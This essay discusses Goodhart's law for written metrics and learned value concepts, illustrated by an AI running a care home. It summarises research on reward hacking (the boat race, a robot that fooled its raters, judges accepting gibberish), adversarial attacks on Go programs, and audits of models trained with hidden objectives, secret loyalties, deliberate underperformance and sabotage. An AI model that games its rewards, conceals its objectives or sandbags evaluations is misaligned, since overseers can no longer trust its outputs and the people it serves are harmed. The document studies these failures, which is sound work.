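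Steiner calls the usual picture, in which an AI's proxy U diverges from people's true values V, "Absolute Goodhart". His alternative, "Relative Goodhart", has no V, so one can only compare sets of inferred values with each other. The usual arguments then imply that these sets disagree in extreme situations. He thinks the whole idea of human preferences breaks down in those situations. He doesn't expect a wonderful future to be found there, and he thinks an AI should avoid pushing the world into them.

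His examples suggest that chosen metrics and learned models should be treated differently. OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for the score. The boat circled to collect the same three bonuses, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. The programmers knew what they wanted but were wrong about what the score would produce, so talking as if they had true values does no harm. In the game Breakout, the score worked well as a reward because the game is too small to contain a perverse way of winning.

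Models that learn human values can fail just as plainly. When people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball by rating its attempts, it learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which made it look to them as if it had succeeded. But a learned model could also recommend something that people aren't competent to judge. Steiner's example is whether people should upload their minds to computers by a process that destroys the original. Similar people might disagree, and one person's answer might depend on the order in which she read certain books.

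Steiner argues that in such cases people have to consider how the AI reached its recommendation. People have what he calls meta-preferences, which are preferences about how others should interpret them and how to settle conflicts among the things they want. The vegetarian might have said years ago that her family should ignore anything she asked for once she was ill, or that they should let her enjoy herself. An AI could learn what she likes to eat and still be wrong about how she wanted her family to treat her requests.

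One reader replied that these difficulties show that values are hard to infer, not that they don't exist. The reader also pointed out that Goodhart's law describes what goes wrong even in the best case, where people do have true values, so dropping that assumption doesn't remove the problem and may make it worse. This seems right, and Steiner doesn't claim to have removed the problem. Another reader objected to the advice to avoid unfamiliar situations, because sometimes every option is unfamiliar. The future will differ from the past, especially if people want AIs to invent new technologies.

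### When a concept splits

Stuart Armstrong, who works on concept extrapolation at the company Aligned AI, wants the AI to notice when it has reached such a point. In his interview with AXRP, he calls it "model splintering" when the features used to define a goal stop occurring together.

Suppose an AI gets its reward from pictures in which "happy" is written across every image of a smiling person and "sad" across every image of an unsmiling one. The AI then learns to change the words, so it can produce frowning people labelled "happy". Its past rewards do not determine whether it was meant to pursue the smile or the word. Armstrong wants the AI to recognize that the two have separated and to generate both as possible meanings of its reward. Byrnes expected that an AI whose web of associations split would somehow decide for itself what it cared about. In the vegetarian's case, the AI Armstrong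 wants would report that what she always said and what she now enjoys no longer agree, and would ask the family which to follow.

Choosing the candidates is harder than this example suggests, because a picture contains hundreds of features that could stop occurring together. People see only two because they judge which features matter.

An old concept can have one obvious successor or several. The everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot things feel. Armstrong's favourite example of success is the path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which its original authors did not intend. He thinks there is no "true essence" of human value for an AI to find, and concludes that no theory guarantees either that alignment will succeed or that it will fail.

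### Where people's own concepts part

If there is no fixed latent, one natural way to judge an AI's concept of well-being is to compare how much it differs from one person's concept with how much people's concepts differ from each other. Alexander (2018) argues in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* that people's concepts can also differ widely. He suggests that happiness is a mixture of correlated things, such as positive emotions and a sense that one's life has meaning. People weigh these differently, which hardly matters when they compare ordinary lives but matters a lot when they try to say who is happiest.

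He thinks morality is similar. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by moral rules agree that one should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But he imagines that a utilitarian with unlimited power would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a believer with the same power would have everyone sing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares these moral systems to train lines around San Francisco that share a track for many stations and then run to opposite ends of the map.

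*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that meaning and positive emotion already conflict in ordinary lives, because the most meaningful life is a constant struggle against adversity. It calls the trade-off perfect, which is surely too strong, since severe depression often takes away both. But even a moderate conflict could make people's concepts of happiness diverge in ordinary settings such as care homes, as well as in strange futures.

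Disagreement about the best option sometimes does little harm. Suppose Bob's and Sally's ratings of possible futures are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, and an AI picks Bob's favourite out of a million. It probably won't be Sally's favourite, but on average she will rate it about 4.4 standard deviations better than a typical future, compared with 4.9 for her own first choice. She loses only about a tenth of what she could have gained. Alexander's examples are much worse, because the believer presumably sees nothing good in the rats. For an outcome to be that bad, the correlation has to break down outside familiar cases.

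### Would a person's concept do any better?

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why Yudkowsky's argument in "Value is Fragile" wouldn't apply equally to other people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content to repeat the best experience endlessly, or to live a simulated life inside a machine, both futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Classical and negative utilitarians may read the same blogs and think in the same way, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss to maximize happiness, while negative utilitarians would empty it because they want only to prevent suffering.

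If very small differences in values are enough to make someone untrustworthy, a person couldn't even trust her future self, whose values might have changed after she read a book or fell in love. Carlsmith calls the hope that people would agree after enough reflection a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

He does not think people are this dangerous to one another. He expects that many of them, given such power, would produce a future much better than a worthless one. He also does not think the human case tells us what to expect from AIs, which he says differ from people psychologically far more than people differ from one another. He names some kinds of values that may not be fragile, including values that give weight to how things go by other people's standards.

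He cites a point from Katja Grace about learned concepts. Networks that generate faces almost never leave out the nose, even though one could call human faces fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look human. A network may be just as unlikely to omit boredom when it learns human values. However, Grace's example concerns faces like those in the training data, and is weaker evidence of what the network would produce if somebody searched for the most facelike image possible.

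If small differences between concepts of well-being ruin everything, then even an AI with a perfect copy of the manager's concept would be a disaster for the residents' relatives, and the mistake would be to let anyone's concept govern the whole future. If small differences are tolerable, an AI whose concept differed from the manager's about as much as her deputy's does might be acceptable too. Whether learned concepts are that close is an empirical question. Language models' associations with abstract words have been found to resemble one another's more than they resemble people's, which suggests that the models' differences from people may be systematic.

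Carlsmith argues that people with different values get along partly because none of them can impose their values on everyone else. He therefore sees much of the alignment problem as being about the balance of power. He adds that a balance among many powerful AIs would do little for people if none of the AIs cared about them.

### Extending concepts as people would

If values are not fully settled in advance, an AI has to do more than match people's verdicts on familiar cases. Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), written after he joined Anthropic, that it also has to extend their concepts to new cases in ways they would endorse on reflection. He compares this to how philosophers revise a principle that gives the wrong answer in an odd case, or keep the principle and give up the intuition. There may be no single correct way to extend current morality to the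 use of pigs in medical experiments, but people can still care that an AI extends it in their way, even though they couldn't say exactly what that way is.

He distinguishes the ability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. A superintelligence will presumably know how people would extend their concepts, so he expects the disposition to be the main difficulty. That disposition may be unusually hard to train, because in ethics no experiment shows whether an answer was right.

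Many mistakes of this sort would not be disasters. People often get philosophical questions wrong without serious consequences. Carlsmith also suggests that unclear cases often matter less precisely because they are unclear. If someone values life and meets a self-replicating computer pattern, the features that make her doubt whether it is alive may also give her less reason to care about it.

Manipulation is his main exception. He thinks it could be an existential catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, yet nobody has a good account of where legitimate persuasion ends. Asking people may not help, because the case may be too complicated for them to follow or there may not be time. The AI may also know that their answer will depend on how it words the question, so it can't ask without influencing the answer.

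Carlsmith qualifies what he wrote in 2025 for cases like this. When a concept needs subtle extension and a mistake could be permanent, he thinks the AI's starting concept and its way of extending it probably have to be much closer to the human ones. He would postpone most such cases by first building AIs that just don't go rogue, then using them to work on the harder cases. He worries that manipulation can't be postponed, because those first AIs will already be able to manipulate the people who work with them.

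One commenter doubts that human evaluators could reliably supervise such training once an AI was optimizing against their judgments. The commenter also points out that people disagree so much about philosophy that many of their philosophical views must be wrong. Developers would have to impose one tradition on everyone or reproduce the full range, errors included, and neither option is attractive.

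Even if the second view is right, part of the original question still stands. People can see that a ward full of secretly sedated residents is badly off without having a theory of true values. In cases like that, what people value is definite enough that a proxy can fail to match it.

In a contested case, such as whether the vegetarian should get her sausages, the complaint count gives no answer, so the staff and her daughter have to discuss it. A learned concept of well-being may produce an answer, and the kitchen may act on it without anyone noticing that there was a decision to make. An AI that reported the conflict, as Armstrong proposes, would prevent this, but only if it could tell that its concept had split.

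## Whether the failure region can be seen in advance

Those who think learned concepts fail worse assume that people can predict where a chosen metric will fail but not where a learned concept will. Nobody seems to have tested this assumption directly on an AI's concept of human values. The closest evidence comes from a game score, a Go program, panels of reward models and audits of language models.

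### Readable is not the same as foreseeable

Anyone could read the metric that the boat-racing agent was following. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) recounts that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had added the game to an internal benchmark for racing agents, assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

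Foreseeing this would have required facts that are not in the scoring rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a boat on the course hits one target every two seconds, and that the lagoon's three targets reappear every five seconds. Racing then yields 0.5 targets a second and circling the lagoon yields 0.6. If the targets took seven seconds to reappear, circling would yield only 0.43, and the agent would score higher by racing under the same rule.

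Someone can understand a rule completely and still not know what maximizes it. The manager can't learn from the complaint count itself that sedating residents would lower it. She foresees that risk only because she knows what sedatives do and has perhaps heard of care homes that misused them.

A manager can at least be sure that some failure region exists. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions hackable if an AI can change its behaviour in a way that raises one and lowers the other. If the AI may adopt any policy, including ones that choose partly at random, every pair is hackable unless one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically. This is because a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it leads to each situation, and when two such functions increase in different directions,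 some change in policy raises one and lowers the other. The result covers both written and learned rewards, but it doesn't show where the failures are or how bad they get. If the AI has only a finite list of policies, some pairs are unhackable, and a manager who lets it choose among five rotas can check all five.

Reading a rule does help in one important way, because people can sometimes prove things about it. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps along the way to a goal. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, each reward equals the change in a score based on the boat's position, such as its distance along the course. Driving back then loses the points earned by driving forward, so a loop earns nothing. Someone who knew this could have looked at the game's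 scoring and asked whether any loop earned points. They could also have stopped every loop from earning points, including loops nobody had thought of, by making the reward potential-based.

Few metrics outside games allow such a proof. If the manager counts each sedative prescription as a complaint, the AI could exhaust the residents with exercise classes instead, or transfer the ones who complain most.

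### A Go program with a blind spot

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The rules of Go define winning exactly. But KataGo chooses its moves with the help of a neural network that has learned to estimate the chance of winning from any position, and nobody can tell by inspecting the network where its estimates will be wrong.

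The researchers trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. The opponents could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. One opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games that followed.

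They repeated the training against the corrected program and got an opponent that lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. This opponent won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move (roughly, the number of positions it examines), which makes it much stronger than any human, the opponent still won 95.7% of games. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the opponent won 72% of 50 games.

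This opponent loses to amateurs. Yet KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records. Without a computer's help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games on a public server, and won even after giving it nine free stones. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

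Go players had used KataGo for about three years to practise and to analyse games but, as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness. Finding the ring attack required training an opponent with about 14% as much computing power as was used to train KataGo. As with the boat race, people missed the failure until an optimizer found it, and could then explain it in a sentence.

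### What the repairs fixed

The two cases differ more in what happened next. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had the program start some of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from ring positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against later versions of this repair and against two repairs of their own. The first was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. The second was a Go program built on a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the usual type caused programs to judge groups of stones too locally.

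| Repair | Result against known attackers | Result against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule against early passing | The passing attacker lost all 1,000 games | The ring attacker won 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| Ring positions in training | The original ring attacker won none of 50 games at 32 visits | Ring attackers won 65% at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 version and 56% at 65,536 visits against the May 2024 version. An attacker with an unrelated trick won 91% at 512 visits against the 2023 version |
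| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Earlier attackers won only a few percent of games | The last attacker in the series won 42% at 65,536 visits. A separately trained one won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | The original ring attacker won 2.5% at 512 visits | A retrained ring attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits |

The repairs stopped the attacks they were designed for and usually made new ones harder to develop. But most of the reliable new attacks were further versions of the ring. The developers therefore knew the general shape of the failure region and still could not remove it. People find the versions hard to tell apart and about equally easy to defend against, but the networks apparently did not learn a general concept of an encircled group that covered all the versions.

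Finding the failures was also much harder than fixing any one of them. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers used 18 times as much computing power as the defender.

The rule against early passing fully solved that problem because it blocked every premature pass, not just those in a set of examples. A potential-based reward would likewise rule out every profitable loop in the boat race. Nobody has a comparable repair for KataGo's judgment of rings. This suggests that being able to read a proxy helps more with repairing it than with predicting how it will fail.

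The Go results are worrying but indirect evidence about an AI's concept of well-being. The concept might work very well in ordinary care but be badly wrong about some kind of case, and correcting it on examples might leave similar cases uncorrected. Errors are also easier to detect in Go in one respect, because the capture of a ring of stones shows that the program misjudged the position, whereas an AI that counts sedated residents as content may never encounter an event that shows it is wrong.

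However, KataGo lost to opponents whose sole aim was to find its mistakes, and it would probably have kept beating everyone else. The residents of a care home are not trying to fool the AI, so its own search for good plans would have to find its mistakes instead. Turner expects an AI with decent values to avoid that kind of search. If he is right, the KataGo results overstate the danger.

### When several judges disagree

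Even if nobody can list a learned evaluator's mistakes, developers might get a warning when it reaches unfamiliar cases. One way is to train several evaluators and watch for disagreement. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tried this with reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. At each of three sizes, they trained five language models from scratch that differed only in random seed. For each task, they then made five reward models from each language model, for a total of 25 per size.

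The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on cases like those in training. For the largest size, accuracy on a summarization task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their errors differed on cases unlike those in training. When reward models built from different starting models each chose the best of 16 outputs, they made different choices more than half the time. Disagreement also grew as reinforcement learning moved a language model away from its original behaviour. Disagreement therefore seems to indicate that a system has left the cases its evaluators were trained on.

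Averaging several reward models also helped. On the summarization task, outputs selected by a single large reward model beat the original system's 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. Selecting by the average of five reward models, trained from different starting models, raised this to 90%.

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five kinds of bad output that all the reward models in a panel rewarded. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. When they trained a summarizer on people's preferences, its summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original text. A summarizer trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. They suggest that optimization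 can push outputs so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this limit does not depend on the particular evaluators. Suppose each of J judges gives a response its true quality plus two errors, a shared error c and an individual error u, all independent of one another and averaging zero. Then

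variance of the panel's average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The second formula does not include the shared error, so judges can agree more closely and still be much less reliable. For example, if a panel of five judges has Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1, its disagreement is 0.8 and the variance of its average error is 0.2. If another panel of five has Var(c) = 0.9 and Var(u) = 0.1, its disagreement is only 0.08, but the variance of its average error is 0.92.

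No analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. If all five rate sedated residents two points too high, they produce the same scores that accurate judges would if sedated residents really were two points better off. Finding the error requires an outside measure of quality. A single outside measure can still mislead, because its random noise looks just like an error the judges share. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated. The manager might compare the judges' scores with a doctor's examinations and, separately, with what residents say once their medication has worn off.

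Developers could apply the same idea to learned concepts by training several AIs and comparing their judgments of unusual care plans. This would reveal errors peculiar to one training run, but it would miss any that all the AIs had learned from the same records, such as the assumption that quiet residents are contented. Those shared errors could be a large part of the problem, because different language models have very similar associations with abstract words.

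A complaint count gives no warning of this kind by itself, but the manager can compare it with other metrics, such as prescriptions and visits from friends. She knows what each one measures, so she can choose metrics that are unlikely to be wrong in the same cases.

### Audits of hidden objectives

Auditors can also examine an AI directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models by doing whatever it believed they would score highly, and not to reveal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

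A contest with only four teams can't show how much the access mattered, but other evidence also suggests that it did. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar contest in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore gave the same model to an AI investigator. The investigator found the hidden objective in only 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were essential to these successes. The developers had used this model while improving the investigator,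 so it may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Marks and colleagues' model is fairly close to the kind of AI that worries people who distrust learned concepts, because it acted on its own idea of what reward models score highly. But its objective was very different from the intended one. Auditors would have much less to find in an AI whose concept of well-being was wrong only about sedation.

*AuditBench* covers more varied cases. Sheshadri and colleagues took 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and implanted each in four models, one for each combination of two implanting methods and two methods of training the model not to confess. This gave them 56 models. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the models. The best additional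 tool, which used a helper model to write many varied passages for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. For models trained with both demonstrations and the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than chatting alone. A model that formed its concept of well-being from records of care would probably be more like the models trained on demonstrations.

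In one of the implanted behaviours, the model gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An investigator chatting with the model will see nothing odd unless it claims to work there. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts against two of the models, because the imagined users kept mentioning Anthropic.

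These models were trained to keep secrets, but an AI with a mistaken concept of well-being may have nothing to hide. If the manager asks whether a sedated resident is doing well, it may answer yes. That would make the error much easier to find than most of those in *AuditBench*, as long as she asks about sedated residents. Lack of concealment has helped in at least one audit. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. However, any auditor would look for sabotage.

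### Behaviours that nobody implanted

Concepts that form in ordinary training may also be harder to find than implanted behaviours. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected strange, unintended behaviours and traced their causes by editing prompts. For example, when explaining a short program, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30, which suggests that the original names caused the mistake.

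Another AI then tried to predict whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour, with or without tools that read the model's internal activity. All three tools had helped in earlier audits of implanted behaviours, but none improved the predictions here. This held for predictors from three companies.

Karvonen and colleagues think the difference is that an implanted behaviour often leaves activity in the network that is out of place in the conversation, and a tool can pick this out. A natural behaviour is usually a reaction to something that belongs in the conversation. The tools tended to show both the cause and the behaviour, but the connection between them appeared in one tool's output for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. In the care home, such a tool might report that the AI is representing "quiet" and "doing well" while it reads a resident's file. Both would be reasonable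 to represent, and nothing would indicate that the AI was inferring one from the other.

This seriously weakens the hope that interpretability will make learned concepts readable, but it is not decisive. The test covered only tools that read a network's activity, and the predictor could not alter the network and watch the result. The test also examined particular behaviours, not the content of any model's concepts.

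A newer method does better on some natural behaviours. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, allowing only a small, random fraction of its adjustable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour, even if it is hidden, should learn it more easily than one that doesn't. The comparison fails if so many parameters can change that every model learns the behaviour, or so few that none does.

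Kane and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Their own test prompts had not revealed this behaviour, but a large automated search by other researchers had. With 5% of the parameters free to change, the behaviour reached 64% of its level with all of them free. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found, the figure was zero. The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the model they were built on, using examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

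Auditors could try this on the care home's AI. If they suspected that its concept of well-being was wrong about sedation, they could train a copy on a few hundred examples of that mistake and see whether it learned the mistake unusually easily. They would not need to know which drug or which kind of resident triggered the mistake. But they would have to think of sedation first, as the manager does when she reads the definition of the complaint count.

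## How quickly quality falls when each kind is optimized

People who can't find a proxy's errors in advance may still notice quality falling and stop optimizing, which works much better if the fall is slow. Researchers have measured this fall under both written and learned rewards, but until recently rarely on the same task. The best-known measurements date from 2022 to 2024 and used models far weaker than today's.

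### Sudden drops under written rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave reinforcement-learning agents nine flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a true reward for each case to measure the harm the flaw caused. Then they made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times as large.

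In one traffic simulation, the true reward favoured short commutes, while the proxy favoured a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car smoothly from a ramp onto a highway. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. The change in behaviour came abruptly at a certain network size, and Pan and colleagues call it a phase transition.

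As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly. The kind of flaw in the proxy seems to have mattered. The true reward fell for only one of the four proxies that included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly, and for four of the five that measured the wrong thing or covered only part of the situation. That fits the staff-hours example, in which wrong weights did little harm. But nine cases are very few, and in Riverraid, where a wrongly weighted proxy did no harm as the networks grew, the true reward did fall when the agent trained for longer.

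In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so checking the correlation would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each detector did little better than chance on at least one of the five tasks.

Someone with different priorities could call two of the five failures improvements. In the epidemic simulation, the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward included the political damage from acting before the public could see a crisis. In the diabetes simulation, the larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was based on the cost to a patient who could not easily afford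 it.

### Why the true reward turns downward

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied how common such declines are. They generated many small artificial environments, drew pairs of random rewards, and blended each pair to make proxies that were closer to or further from the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 tests, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimized the proxy harder. Because the rewards were random, this is not an estimate of how often a deliberately chosen metric will fail.

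Geometry explains why optimizing a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. As in the argument about hackable rewards, expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so every reward has a fixed direction in which it increases fastest. The achievable frequencies form a region with flat walls. Optimization first moves straight in the proxy's direction, and if this is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a wall, it has to turn and follow the wall, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

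For example, suppose the care home's score for avoiding complaints is 2a + s, where a is the daily hours of attention each resident gets and s is the dose of sedatives. Suppose the residents' well-being is 2a − s. If the AI starts from zero and raises the score in the steepest way, it adds two hours of attention for every unit of sedative. If staff can give at most three hours, the AI reaches that limit at a dose of 1.5, where the score is 7.5 and well-being is 4.5. After that, only sedatives can raise the score. At a dose of 5, the score is 11 and well-being has fallen to 1.

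This suggests a rule for stopping early. The developers choose an angle θ that they believe is at least as large as the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's, and stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its gain without constraints. In the example the angle is 53 degrees, so they should stop when the gain falls below 80% of the unconstrained rate. It falls to 45% when the AI reaches the limit on attention, so they stop there, with well-being at its peak of 4.5. If they had wrongly assumed an angle of at most 20 degrees, the threshold would have been 34% and the AI would have gone on sedating people.

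The rule prevented the decline in every test. But it ends optimization as soon as any reward within the angle could start to fall, which is often too early. The average loss from this was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments, which would be difficult for something like well-being. The geometry is the same whether people wrote the proxy or a network learned it.

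### The curve for learned rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements for learned rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

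They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured the distance d from the original language model, defined as the square root of the KL divergence. If R is the improvement in the gold score, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

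reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β how strongly it later backfires. Both depend on the reward model.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β = 2.5, where the improvement is 1.25. Reaching that point requires choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among 60,000, more than forty times as many, raises d to about 3.16 and lowers the improvement to 1.16, a loss of only 7%. The score returns to its starting level at d = 5, which would require about 200 billion answers. Beyond that, the formula predicts losses without limit.

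Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. If β fell to 0.15 in the example and α stayed the same, quality would peak at an improvement of 1.67, when choosing among about 180,000 answers. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, but beyond that they improved steadily with more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Gao and colleagues also tried two sizes of language model, and quality peaked at almost the same distance for both. In the traffic simulation, by contrast, larger agents did more damage.

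*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues add that their curves leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. The gold standard is itself a learned proxy, so the curves measure how far one network's scores drift from another's. One of their examples shows how far the gold model can be from human judgment. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten answers was "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural vulnerability that lets water in, and the gold model scored it higher, at 0.55.

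The smooth curves are averages over many questions, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that learned proxies fail more gently. On a single question, the change can be abrupt. For the riddle about holes, the answer chosen as the best of 100 was about a tornado, and its gold score was −0.34. Averaging many such jumps produces a smooth line. Pan and colleagues looked at one simulation at a time, where a single new strategy could change the whole result. They also compared agents of different sizes, whereas Gao and colleagues mostly followed how far one language model had moved. The difference between abrupt and gradual failure may therefore come from the method as much as from the proxy.

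### Learned judges against answer checks

A more direct test is to optimize against a learned judge and a programmed check on the same task. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), programmed checks are precise but brittle outside their domain, while trained reward models generalize better but are the easiest to game. Experiments in mathematics mostly support this.

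In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models on grade-school maths problems. The rewards came from another language model, the judge, which was given the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. As a control, Wang repeated the training with rewards from a program that checked the final number. The table gives the results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters.

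| Source of reward | Correct answers, start → step 150 | Answers the judge accepts, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the answer | 33% → 32% | – |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Llama judge, 3 billion | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% |
| Llama judge, 8 billion | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
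| OLMo judge, 1 billion | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| OLMo judge, 7 billion | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% |

Within each family, the larger judge did less damage. But no judge clearly improved accuracy, and judges of similar size differed a lot. The answer check did not clearly improve this model's accuracy either, at least within 150 steps. It did raise the larger 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while none of the judges detectably improved it. The wrong answers were often fluent. In one that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

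Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used harder maths problems. The programmed checks almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of right ones, usually because the answer was in an unexpected format. So the researchers added a learned verifier to re-examine the answers the program rejected. The model trained with an ordinary small language model as the added verifier averaged 57.3 on maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for the model trained with the program alone.

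They then trained the verifier for this job, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of test answers but much worse when a model was optimized against it. After about 450 rounds of training, the rewards it gave surged, while a stronger model's assessment of the same answers eventually fell steeply. The model in training had learned to submit a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. A different verifier, which gave its verdict without writing its reasoning first, stayed accurate throughout.

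The ordinary verifier also wasn't exploited during training, but perhaps only by luck. In a separate test it accepted 24% of answers that consisted of empty symbols, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover this flaw. A learned proxy can therefore look robust because optimization hasn't yet been strong enough to expose its flaws.

The program did better in both experiments, but it is hardly a proxy, because comparing an answer with the known solution checks almost exactly what people want. Nobody has such a check for well-being, and the complaint count is a much cruder proxy.

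### When the written reward does worse

In one experiment, the written proxies were cruder and the learned judge did better. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a small language model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. A good explanation cites the features of the request that determined the decision and leaves out the others. Because only 124,416 requests were possible, they could compute exactly which features mattered.

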